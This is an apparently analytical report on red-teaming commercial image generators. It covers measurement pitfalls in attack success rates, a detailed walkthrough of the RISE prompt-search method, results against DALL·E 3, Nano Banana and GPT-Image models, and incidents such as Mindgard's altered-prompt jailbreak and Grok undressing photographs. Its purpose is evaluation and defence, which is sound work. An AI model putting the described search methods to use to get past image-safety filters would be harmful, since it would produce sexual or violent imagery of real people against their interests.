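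Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same problem in published comparisons of attacks on text models. One paper reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival, but allowed its own method 392 answers per request and the rival only one answer. In their own experiment on a Llama 2 model, repeating each request 50 times without changes succeeded for 83 per cent of requests. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had reached 88 per cent on that model with a similar number of tries. A search tool that gets many attempts should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

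### What makes two rates comparable

Even with equal numbers of attempts, a judge can make two equally safe generators look different. If *a* is the true share of violations, *c* is the judge's recall and *f* is the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate for single attempts is

*R* = *c* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

In the example of 1,000 prompts, *a* is 0.01, *c* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.02, so the reported rate is 2.7 per cent instead of 1. Solving for *a* gives a correction,

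*a* = (*R* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*),

but it works only if *c* and *f* come from images like the ones in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true rate of 50 per cent each and a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. Gemini's precision for nudity also varied between products, from 0.51 on Google's Nano Banana Pro to 0.87 on Leonardo.ai, another commercial generator.

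A reported attack success rate is therefore comparable with another only if both state the following:

- the product, its version, its moderation setting and the test dates
- the rule under test and how the criteria treat borderline images
- where the prompts came from, and how many requests the search used
- whether the rate is a share of prompts or of images, with the counts
- how many images each prompt received, and how many had to be violations
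- the judge, its threshold, and how the testers counted its refusals
- whether the same judge also guided the search
- the judge's precision and recall on labelled images from that product and that search tool, and how the testers sampled them
- who the human reviewers were, how well they agreed, and whether one, a majority or all of them had to confirm a violation

Testers should also keep each image's score and label, since they cannot recalculate a summary percentage under another definition of failure without them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their comparison because the existing records lacked the detail they needed.

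## Repeated searches against commercial image generators

Commercial image generators block most attempts, so a search has few successes to learn from. Kharlapenko and colleagues designed RISE for this situation. It improves approaches rather than individual prompts. An approach is a set of plain-language instructions telling a language model how to turn a rule and a scene into a prompt. One approach can produce hundreds of different prompts, and the search can learn from a success by any of them.

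### How RISE develops approaches

The researchers first write the judge's criteria and three to five one-sentence scenes, which describe the content of a picture without evasive wording. A language model then writes 16 variations on a short general instruction, and each variation starts its own population of approaches. The populations develop in parallel, and each repeats the same steps.

1. The software picks one approach from the population as a parent.
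2. A language model reads the parent, its recent prompts, their scores and the judge's explanations, and writes a revised approach.
3. The revised approach produces one prompt per scene, and the image generator gets each prompt three times. If the result is more than 0.05 below the parent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, the software drops the newcomer.
4. Otherwise the newcomer goes through a larger test with more prompts and joins the population, which holds at most 50 approaches.

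In step 1, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = σ(10 × (*F* − *M*)) / (1 + *n*),

where *F* is the approach's score, *M* is the median score, and *n* is the number of times the software has already picked this approach. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose an approach scores 0.6 and the median is 0.4. Its weight is σ(2) = 0.88 at first, but only 0.22 after three turns as a parent. An average approach that has never had a turn has a weight of 0.5, so by then it is the likelier choice.

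An approach's score is the average score of its three best prompts. Suppose three of approach A's nine prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other six score zero, while all nine of approach B's prompts score 0.3. Averaging all nine would put B slightly ahead, at 0.30 against 0.27, but averaging the best three puts A ahead, at 0.8 against 0.3. On a service that blocks nearly everything, A is the one worth developing, because it has already produced something close to a violation.

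Every ten steps, each population also sends one approach to another population at random. It never sends its best approach, because copies of it would soon take over every population. Every seven steps, a language model summarises what has worked and failed across all the populations and makes up to five recommendations for later revisions.

This first phase is limited to 2,500 requests, and step 3 alone takes 9 to 15, so each population can try at most about 17 newcomers.

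In the second phase, the software freezes the five best approaches and divides another 1,500 requests among them. It uses a standard rule called UCB1, which always picks the option with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of tests so far and *n* is the number that went to this option. Suppose that after 100 tests one approach has an average of 0.5 from 40 tests and another has 0.3 from five. Their values are 0.98 and 1.66, so the weaker one gets the next test, because five tests are too few to write it off. As the tests accumulate, most of the budget goes to whichever approaches keep scoring well. Each approach also gets new scenes from time to time, based on which earlier scenes scored high or low.

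### Removing one part at a time

Kharlapenko and colleagues switched off parts of the first phase to measure how much each contributed. They ran these tests on their own FLUX.2 set-up with the strict filter, and the automated judge scored the results. The last two rows come from a separate batch of runs, so they have their own reference value.

| Change | Success rate | Unchanged version |
|---|---|---|
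| Score an approach by its best three prompts instead of its best five | 2.4% | 2.87% |
| Score an approach by the average of all its prompts | 0.92% | 2.87% |
| No exchange between populations | 0.56% | 2.87% |
| Update the shared summary every three steps instead of seven | 2.06% | 2.87% |
| Give the prompt writer the rule but no scene | 0.20% | 2.87% |
| Give it the rule and a library of existing prompts | 0.50% | 2.87% |
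| Improve individual prompts instead of approaches | 0.9% | 3.67% |
| Start from a minimal instruction, without general guidance | 0.3% | 3.67% |

The smaller differences, such as 2.4 or 2.06 per cent against 2.87, may be chance, because results for the unchanged version also varied. It averaged 4.75 per cent over three full-size runs but reached 3.67 per cent in a single run in the other batch. The large falls are probably real, although some are based on few successes. A run of 2,500 requests tests about 830 prompts, so 3.67 per cent is about 31 successes and 0.9 per cent is seven or eight.

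The fivefold increase in success rate is hard to attribute to the exchanges. If a step means one newcomer per population, a run of 2,500 requests includes only one exchange, and these runs were smaller. The paper also reports no repeated runs for this comparison.

The row on individual prompts best supports the paper's main idea, because the search procedure stayed the same and only what it searched over changed. Searching over approaches also produced more varied prompts. In a separate comparison at about 5,000 requests, prompts that RPG-RT derived from the same starting prompt had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for prompts that RISE derived from the same scene. When the researchers gave RPG-RT simpler starting prompts, it found no violations.

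The last row of the table weakens the paper's claim that the criteria and the scenes are the only human input. Without the general guidance the researchers wrote for the language model, the search found almost nothing. Anyone who runs such a tool therefore also has to maintain that guidance, and a search that finds little may reflect weak guidance rather than a strong defence.

Sending more requests did not raise the failure rate. Two runs of 10,000 requests had rates of 4.6 and 5.6 per cent, about the same as runs a quarter of that size, so they would have found roughly four times as many failures.

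### Results on commercial services

The main results are for female nudity, which all the tested services forbid. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of its three images is a violation. In the "confirmed" columns, people had to agree that the image was explicit.

| Service | First phase, confirmed | Second phase, flagged by the judge | Second phase, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
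| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

On a fourth service, Leonardo.ai, the first phase alone reached 40.1 per cent.

The headline figures, in the last column, measure success after a search has picked its five best approaches, so they are higher than the rate for the whole campaign. At three requests per prompt, the two budgets allow about 830 and 500 prompts. If RISE used both budgets fully, it found about 110 successful prompts on DALL·E 3, 95 on Nano Banana 2 and 29 on GPT-Image-2, or one for every 36, 42 and 138 requests respectively. The paper does not sort the successful prompts by cause, so the 110 on DALL·E 3 could come from a few weaknesses.

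The paper also gives no confidence intervals for these rates. With 500 prompts, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-Image-2 would be about 2 to 5 per cent, and for DALL·E 3 about 11 to 17 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because the prompts come from only five approaches and the paper reports one search per service.

The 13 per cent figure is a share of prompts, each with three attempts, and applies to DALL·E 3. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) calls it a share of attempts and attributes it to ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn DALL·E 3 from its developer interface months earlier, and the rate for the newer OpenAI model in the study was a quarter of DALL·E 3's.

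Results for nudity are also a poor guide to results for other kinds of content. The next table shows estimates for four more categories. Kharlapenko and colleagues calculated all but one of these estimates by multiplying the share of prompts that the judge flagged by the judge's precision on a labelled sample.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% (people reviewed every flagged image) | 47.0% | 11.2% |
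| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 has a low rate for nudity, at 3.3 per cent, but its estimated rate for hate is more than nine times as high. Some of the figures for DALL·E 3 come from a different prompt writer, and the budgets varied, so small differences between services are not meaningful.

The nudity results can be used to check the correction by precision. On DALL·E 3, people confirmed 55 per cent of the flagged prompts in the second phase, and the measured precision was 67 per cent. The figures were 60 and 56 per cent on Nano Banana 2, and 65 and 68 per cent on GPT-Image-2. The correction therefore seems reasonable for nudity. It may be worse for hate and suicide, where annotators agreed less and the samples were small.

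### Old prompts on new systems

Prompts that succeed against one system can reveal little about another, as the collection released with DREAM shows. Half of its 2,048 prompts came from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text filter, and half from one with an image filter. The judge flagged 0.8 per cent of them, or about 16 prompts, on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. People did not confirm the 16, so the true number may be lower. A company that tested GPT-Image-2 only with this collection would have found no failures, but RISE found real ones.

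This is evidence of poor transfer between systems more than of ageing, because the paper has no earlier result for the same prompts on DALL·E 3. Showing that prompts age requires testing them on the same service twice. The paper comes closest to this with two prompt-rewriting methods for which other researchers had reported successes on DALL·E 3. In the new tests, both methods scored zero on DALL·E 3, even by the methods' own judges. OpenAI had probably improved its defences in the meantime, although the tests also used different starting prompts.

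A prompt search can also stop working because the language model that writes the prompts starts to refuse. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to replace the language models in both rewriting methods for this reason. A team that relies on a hosted language model may have the same problem and, if careless, would report it as an improvement in the image generator.

The clearest evidence of staleness comes from the FLUX.2 set-up, where tools trained against the loose filter scored zero once the researchers tightened its threshold. Retraining at the strict setting did not help. When the researchers gathered training examples for one of the older tools, 1,444 requests at the loose setting produced 51 images that the judge counted as violations, while 1,550 requests at the strict setting produced three. Versions of the tool trained on those three images also scored zero.

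This zero result comes from 75 prompts with five images each, so it rules out failure rates above roughly 0.8 per cent of images only for that tool. On the same strict setting, which had blocked the older attack tools, the newer search RISE succeeded with 4.75 per cent of its prompts, which means at least 1.6 per cent of its images.

Blocking a particular prompt gives even less protection. The security company Mindgard slightly altered a widely shared prompt meant to produce humorous results and got violent and sexualised images from ChatGPT. OpenAI then added safeguards, but further small changes to the wording still got past them, according to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

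### The October re-test

After the original tests, OpenAI and Google released new image models, and White Circle ran RISE against them. In October 2026, press reports said that both were easier to get past than their predecessors. EURweb, which relays the outlet Startup Fortune, gives these rates:

| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
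| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

The newer figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. White Circle's September preprint doesn't contain them, and EURweb doesn't give the budget, the number of prompts or the moderation setting. EURweb reports the same rule of one violation in three images and describes criteria "calibrated against human reviewers", which could mean that people confirmed every success or only that they helped tune the judge.

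The table gives human-confirmed rates for the earlier models. If the newer rates are the judge's own, they should be compared with the judge's rates for the earlier models. The increases would then be from 15.8 to 20.7 per cent and from 5.1 to 7.8 per cent. With 500 prompts per model, only the first increase would be statistically significant, and only barely.

It is also unclear where the new searches started. According to the preprint, a search on a new target can start from approaches found in an earlier search. If White Circle tested Flare starting from approaches it had found on GPT-Image-2, the newer model faced a better-prepared attacker, and its rate could be higher even if it is just as safe.

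Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, citing Ars Technica, reports two possible explanations from White Circle. Newer models may be better at following unusual instructions, including those in a tester's prompt, or developers may have put more effort into capabilities than into protection. Neither explanation has been proven. TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* mentions that Google promised better instruction-following in Nano Banana 2.1. That promise fits the first explanation but does not test it. OpenAI and Google did not initially respond to Ars Technica's questions about the results.

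For OpenAI, a simpler possibility is that the result may depend on which Images 2.5 model is compared with GPT-Image-2. Images 2.5 has two models for developers, and PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* describes Flare as the fast one and Sunburst as the more precise one. EURweb gives a result only for Flare. In OpenAI's own test, Flare let through slightly more violations than Sunburst overall, though OpenAI does not report whether the difference is statistically significant.

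White Circle is a security company, and its founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent evaluations of these systems, according to Infobae. Such a rule would probably create business for companies like his, and a report that new models are getting worse supports the case for it. The company's own staff also labelled the images for the September study, but their review cut the headline rate for DALL·E 3 from 24.4 to 13.3 per cent, which one would not expect if they were trying to inflate it. OpenAI also has an interest in good results on its own system cards. White Circle said it would publish the code, so outsiders should be able to check the method, but not the particular images behind the October figures.

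The increases are large enough to take seriously, but the sizes should be treated as provisional until White Circle publishes the counts and settings.

### Fixed and adversarial results on the same models

Like White Circle, XSafeAI combined a fixed list with attacks on commercial image generators in its January 2026 evaluation. The paper version, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), covers seven models, including two image generators. Its contributors include researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

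| Model | Safe rate on the fixed list | Worst-case safe rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | 52% | 54% |
| ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 | 40% | 20% |

The models rank in the same order on the fixed list and under the attacks, but the gap between them grows from 12 points on the list to 34 under the attacks. Nano Banana Pro's rate barely differs between the columns. The two tests used different prompts, so the similar rates don't show that the attacks had no effect on it.

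XSafeAI also found that Seedream refused more requests than Nano Banana Pro, but its images were more toxic when its filters failed. Seedream would therefore have ranked higher in a test that counted refusals, but lower in one that measured the severity of failures.

The attacks came from two published methods. Kharlapenko and colleagues got no nudity from DALL·E 3 with one of them, while close to half of Nano Banana Pro's results in January were unsafe by the worst-case measure. The two studies differ in targets, judges and content, so their results don't conflict, but they show that it would be misleading to call an attack method effective or ineffective without naming the system.

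Flare failed half as often as Images 2.0 on the sexual prompts in OpenAI's fixed list, but more than twice as often as GPT-Image-2 in White Circle's adaptive search. These results may or may not conflict, because the tests differ in several ways.

**Sample size.** OpenAI's result is probably based on two failures for Flare and four for Images 2.0, among 193 prompts. If Flare's true failure rate on such prompts were 2.4 times that of Images 2.0, as White Circle's figures suggest, and the six failures were independent, there would be about a 7 per cent chance that Flare accounted for two or fewer of them. That is unlikely, but not statistically significant by the usual standard. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence that Flare is safer, and it does not rule out that Flare is worse.

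OpenAI's category covers sexual content in general, while White Circle looked only for explicit female nudity. The prompts also test different parts of the system. On OpenAI's list, the older model produced a safe picture for only 10.4 per cent of the sexual prompts, and the safeguards stopped nearly all the rest. Most of these prompts evidently led to something that the filters recognise. RISE does not reward refusals, so it moves towards prompts that get past the filters. A new model could therefore do better on OpenAI's prompts but worse on the ones RISE finds.

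**Interface.** OpenAI tested its "end-to-end safety system", which includes a language model that can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. White Circle's original tests used the developer interface, where that check may be absent or different. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 refused to make fake identity documents of minors in the app but made them through the developer interface. AI or Not sells detection software, and its press release concerns forged documents, so it shows only that the app and the developer interface can behave differently.

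OpenAI reports one outcome per prompt, while White Circle allows three images per prompt, so Flare's 7.8 per cent of prompts could correspond to anything from 2.6 to 7.8 per cent of images. This difference helps explain why White Circle's rates are higher, but it does not explain the change of direction, because the same rule applied to both models.

**Correlated prompts.** If White Circle's 500 prompts per model were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as 3.3 against 7.8 per cent only about twice in 1,000 tests. But they probably come from five approaches, and prompts from one approach tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with

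effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number per approach, and *r* measures how alike the results within an approach are. With 100 prompts per approach and a modest *r* of 0.05, the 500 prompts are worth only

500 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 84.

If the success rates of Flare's five approaches typically lay about six percentage points from their average, which is quite possible, *r* would be 0.05. The probability of a difference this large by chance then rises to about 20 per cent. For Google's two models it rises to about 4 per cent, so the evidence for that increase is stronger, provided that people confirmed the successes on both models.

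Luck adds to the uncertainty, because a search that happens to find one very good approach will produce a high rate. The repeated runs on FLUX.2 are somewhat reassuring, since their rates stayed between about 3.7 and 5.6 per cent. However, those runs cover only the first phase, and a result from five selected approaches is likely to vary more.

The two results for Flare are compatible, because it may produce fewer violations on a broad list of prompts and still have a gap that a determined searcher can exploit more easily than before. Flare may also not have changed much in either direction.

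A better comparison would run at least three new searches against each model in the same week, through the same interface and from the same starting instructions. Reviewers would label the images without knowing which model made them. The testers would then try the prompts that succeeded on each model against the other. If GPT-Image-2 blocked most of the prompts found on Flare, while Flare failed to block most of those found on GPT-Image-2, then Flare, the newer model, would be weaker in a way that luck in the searches could not easily explain. OpenAI could run the same experiment on the even newer Images 2.6 and record which safety layer missed each image.

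## What volunteers, outside testers and incidents have found

A prompt search builds on the instructions and scenes its designers supply. Volunteers, outside researchers and ordinary users start from different ideas, and some of the failures they found involve things the searches never covered.

### A contest for harmless-looking prompts

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round of a public contest to find prompts that look harmless but produce harmful images. The round ran from July to October 2023. Anyone could type a prompt into a website, which returned up to 12 images from five models (DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion) without revealing which model made each one. Participants who saw a harmful image could submit it with its prompt and explain what was wrong with it.

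Five professional raters checked each submission. The participant earned a fifth of a point for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and the organisers multiplied the total by a score for variety. 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. One participant tried about 7,000 prompts and supplied 37 per cent of the submissions, so the researchers analysed only a sample of that person's work.

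The researchers also ran the submissions through their own safety classifiers, five for text and seven for images. In the table, a prompt or image counts as safe if at least three of the five raters called it safe.

| Prompt, according to raters | Prompt, according to classifiers | Submissions | Images that raters considered unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 657 | 64.1% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 132 | 37.1% |
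| Unsafe | Safe | 504 | 86.7% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 227 | 73.1% |

The text classifiers missed 504 (69 per cent) of the 731 prompts that the raters considered unsafe. The image classifiers missed 14 per cent of the unsafe images. Quaye and colleagues report nearly 10 per cent, which is the number of missed unsafe images as a share of all submitted images.

The table's percentages imply about 1,073 unsafe images, of which about 215 came from prompts that the text classifiers flagged. A prompt filter built from these classifiers would therefore have stopped 20 per cent of the unsafe images, while an image check would have stopped 86 per cent. The comparison disadvantages the prompt filter, because participants were trying to write prompts that looked harmless. By the raters' standards they often failed, and only about 470 submissions, or 31 per cent, combined a safe prompt with an unsafe image.

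Participants found problems that the organisers had not anticipated. They chose "no concrete attack" or "other" for 56 per cent of submissions when asked how their prompts worked. Some prompts relied on double meanings, religious rules or expressions that are offensive in one country and harmless in another. A language model that writes prompts in fluent English might never produce such prompts, and a judge might not mark the results as failures.

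The professional raters often didn't recognise stereotypes or bias either. Participants reported them in 407 submissions, but a majority of raters applied that label to only three images, and at least one rater applied it to 150. By contrast, participants reported 821 sexual images and a majority of raters confirmed 769. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype, and concede that their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. A team that keeps only the failures most of its reviewers recognise may discard most of the cultural problems a contest was meant to find.

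The contest also had cultural gaps. Website statistics suggest that more than 70 per cent of participants were in North America or Europe, and hardly any were in Africa. The organisers later started a campaign to recruit people in sub-Saharan Africa.

The 1,518 submissions and 12,000 prompts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because participants kept changing their prompts until something went wrong, each prompt produced several images, and nobody had to submit every harmful image they saw. The researchers also declined to rank the five models, partly because the companies could change their filters during the contest.

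### Extending human prompts with language models

Contests are slow, so *From Seed to Harvest* tested whether language models could expand the set of prompts that volunteers had found. By then the contest had run for four rounds and collected 3,748 different prompts. The researchers chose 1,000 of them, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence, and identified seven general approaches in the participants' explanations.

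For each of seven approaches, four language models each wrote five variations on every original prompt. From these 20 candidates, software kept four that differed in meaning, which gave 28 new prompts for every original. The language models refused some requests, so the final set had 27,650 prompts instead of 28,000. Producing it took about 12 hours of computing.

Tools such as FLIRT also start from handwritten prompts, but they use the resulting images to decide what to try next. Here the language models received no feedback from an image generator. The method can therefore quickly build a large fixed test set, but adapting it to a particular product would take a further search.

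The researchers compared the combined set with the human originals and with two sets written by language models. For one set, the models were given the human prompts but not the approaches. For the other, they were given only the approaches. Three automated classifiers scored the images: NudeNet, Stable Diffusion's own filter and Q16, which detects inappropriate content in general.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 | Locations named | Entropy |
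|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 | 5.28 |
| Machine, from human prompts only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 | 6.34 |
| Machine, from approaches only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 | 5.99 |
| Combined | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 | 7.48 |

The combined set's success rate was clearly lower than that of the human prompts according to two of the three judges and more than twice as high according to the third, though the paper calls the two comparable. The comparison also favours the human prompts, because their rates come from images that participants had already selected as harmful, while the rates for the combined set cover every image. A fair test would have generated new images from the 1,000 original prompts.

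Another reason to doubt the rates is that the software flagged images from prompts about bias about as often as images from sexual prompts. Stable Diffusion's filter, which looks for sexual content, flagged 40.7 per cent of the images from the combined set's prompts about bias and 39.6 per cent of those from its sexual prompts. NudeNet flagged 31.1 and 35.6 per cent respectively. The older image models in the study may often have produced nudity whatever the subject, or many of the flags may have been false alarms. The published rates come from software alone, so they can't show which explanation is right.

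The evidence on variety is better. Entropy measures how many locations appear and how evenly the prompts are spread over them. If *pᵢ* is location *i*'s share of all mentions,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

and 2^*H* is the number of equally common locations that would give the same result. This comes to about 39 for the human prompts and 179 for the combined set.

Some of the increase comes from the combined set having more than 27 times as many prompts. But the set written from the approaches alone had only 1,050 prompts, about as many as the human set, and still named more than twice as many locations. Some of the increase also comes from one of the seven approaches, which tells the language models to change or add a location. Naming 535 locations shows that the prompts cover more of the world, but not that they expose more kinds of failure. The paper warns that language models trained mainly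 on English may fall back on stereotypes when they write about other cultures. People who know those cultures are still needed to write some of the starting prompts and to judge the images.

### A popular instruction with a small change

Users can also find dangerous wording by accident. In its tests of ChatGPT, Mindgard altered a popular instruction. Neither the original nor the altered version asked for violence or nudity. The BBC reviewed some of the graphic and sexualised pictures that resulted, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. The pictures presumably also got past OpenAI's check on finished images.

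Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2026 and received an automated reply. Its researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but minor changes to the wording got round the block. OpenAI added later safeguards only after the BBC had asked about the problem in June, and Mindgard says small changes got past those too.

According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT found generating disturbing images from a simple prompt*, OpenAI said part of the problem was that ChatGPT had made up a picture in response to an incomplete request instead of asking the user for what was missing. OpenAI said it was working on this. Fixing it could stop many differently worded prompts from producing such images.

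Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from the publicity, but OpenAI acknowledged the problem. The case is good evidence that the failure existed and that the first block was too narrow, though it doesn't show how often ordinary users would have encountered it.

A follow-up in July illustrates the difficulty. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the technique also worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, and that Mindgard supplied a video of it working. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts may be right. If a prompt works once in 20 attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is

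0.95¹⁰ = 60 per cent.

Without the number of attempts on each side, nobody can calculate a success rate.

### Requests that needed no search

In January 2026, Grok complied with users' requests to undress people in photographs. The users asked directly, so the incident is weak evidence of how Grok would withstand a skilled attacker. According to Axios, a continuing lawsuit claims that Grok also created sexual abuse images of children. Reports of successful requests don't include how many similar requests Grok refused, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

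AI Forensics, a non-profit, studied the same kind of misuse on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and small web applications called Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three separate investigations.

A language model first reviewed the source code of popular Spaces. It found a check on the finished picture in 3 per cent of them, and no checks on prompts or uploaded pictures. This kind of review can miss protection built into a model or running on another company's server.

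The researchers tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model one AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress her, and seven complied. A single trial can show that a model can comply with such a request, but not how often it would. The other two models might still comply if given a different picture or wording.

To learn what users wanted, AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces online for a week. These decoys recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and a language model sorted them.

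- 73 per cent of the requests were sexual.
- Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. That is about 61 per cent of all requests.
- 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests targeted a minor, which comes to about 53 requests.
- Only 3.6 per cent of the requests involved a recognisable person such as a celebrity.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73 per cent a lower bound, because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. But it could be too high, because everyone received an error message and a user who tried again in different words would have been counted twice. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no account or device data, so they can't tell how many people wrote the requests. They checked a sample of the language model's decisions by hand but do not report the model's accuracy. The figures cover only a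 few free tools on one platform, and the mix of requests on ChatGPT may be very different.

Even so, the record suggests that plain requests to sexualise private individuals deserve a large share of testing effort, although the published search tools start from text and mostly test for nudity in invented scenes.

### What a search over text prompts misses

When a user uploads a photograph, the same prompt can be harmless or abusive depending on who is pictured. Testers therefore have to vary the photograph as well as the prompt, which takes many more tests. If RISE tried every prompt three times on each of 20 photographs, its usual budget would cover only 41 prompts instead of about 830. Research in 2026 also found weaknesses that attackers could exploit through image inputs.

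Edits are also harder to judge. A product's rules may allow a picture of an invented adult but forbid the same picture with a real person's face. A judge given only the edited picture can't tell the two cases apart, so it needs the original photograph for comparison. Neither the original nor the edit shows whether the person consented, so a workable rule can't depend on consent. It could, for example, forbid every sexualised edit of a photograph that appears to show a real person.

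Another problem is that several edits, each acceptable on its own, may together produce an unacceptable picture. Ten possible edits at each of four turns give 10,000 sequences. A judge should compare the last picture with the original as well as with the one before it, since comparing only neighbouring steps could miss the overall change. Adversarial Nibbler used single text prompts and AI Forensics sent each model a single request, so neither provides evidence about such sequences.

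Prompt search is also meant for products that are supposed to refuse certain requests. If a product's owner has decided to allow certain pictures, or has never installed a check, the first prompt may succeed. The measured success rate is then near 100 per cent, but there is no filter to repair, so the owner would need to change the product's rules or add the missing check. Axios quotes a warning in Grok's terms of service that some features or suggestive language may lead to sexual or violent dialogue, which suggests that SpaceXAI accepts some output that other companies try to prevent.

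Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but most of the Spaces that AI Forensics examined had no check to enforce it. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter asking the company what review it had applied to hosted tools before they became public.

Decisions by one company can affect many products. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a similar supply chain for open-weight video models, in which tens of developers supply hundreds of applications and millions of users. The company that trains a model, the platform that hosts it and the person who builds an application can each leave safety checks to someone else.

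Testers can find the most obvious gaps with little effort by sending plain requests before they start a search. In August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced that a prototype had automated this kind of testing, identifying Spaces that could produce intimate images of people without their consent. Plain requests won't expose everything, though. Han's *Open Models, Open Risks* (2026) found image models on Hugging Face that seemed benign until systematic testing revealed unsafe behaviour.

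According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, an EU ban will apply from 2 December 2026 to systems designed to make this kind of image and to systems without reasonable safeguards against it.

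## From a found prompt to a tested fix

After a search finds a prompt that produces a prohibited picture, the system's owner has to fix the system and check that the fix works on prompts the engineers have never seen. OpenAI's system cards describe parts of this process but not who makes each decision, so the table gives one workable division of labour, not a particular company's practice.

| Step | Who decides, and what | Record |
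|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The head of the red team decides that a release, an incident or the calendar calls for a search | Reason, product version and settings |
| Search | The red team chooses the rule, the tool and the number of requests | Every prompt, image, refusal and score |
| Human confirmation | Trained reviewers decide whether each flagged picture breaks the rule | Each reviewer's label and the version of the rule |
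| Grouping by cause | Engineers decide which failures one repair should fix | The group, and which layers missed it |
| Severity rating | The policy team ranks the groups | Rating and reasons |
| Choice of layer | The engineers who run the safety mechanisms decide where to make the repair | Options and expected side effects |
| Re-test | Testers who did not build the repair decide whether it works | Results on old, held-out, harmless and newly found prompts |
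| Release | A named manager accepts or rejects the remaining risk | Decision, objections and conditions |
| Monitoring | The operations team decides when events after release justify a new search | User reports, blocked requests and confirmed failures |

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, recommends "break-fix cycles", which alternate tests and repairs until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming toolkit, stores prompts, responses and scores in a database, so it can keep much of the search record. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before basing decisions on them. The steps from confirmation to severity rating in the table provide this analysis.

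### Sorting the failures

Most triggers for a new search are changes the owner makes, such as a new model or a looser filter, but outside research can also be one. *FVH-Bench* (October 2026) reported results for eleven image generators on requests for "functionally harmful" images, which can help someone carry out a misuse without looking shocking. On average, the generators refused 2.45 per cent of the requests, and they frequently produced images that would have supported the misuse. An owner whose searches cover only nudity and violence has good reason to start a new one after such a result.

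Automated judges make many mistakes, so people should confirm each failure before anyone starts a repair. Engineers can then use the logs to provisionally group prompts that broke the same rule and got past the same layers. Wording is a poorer guide, because differently worded prompts can share a cause, as the variations on Mindgard's prompt did. The repair also tests the grouping, because if half the prompts in a group still work afterwards, the group had at least two causes.

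The severity rating should depend on the harm one picture can do and how easily an ordinary user could get it, not on the number of prompts in the group. A group of two prompts that sexualise a real person's photograph should rank above a group of 60 that produce mild gore.

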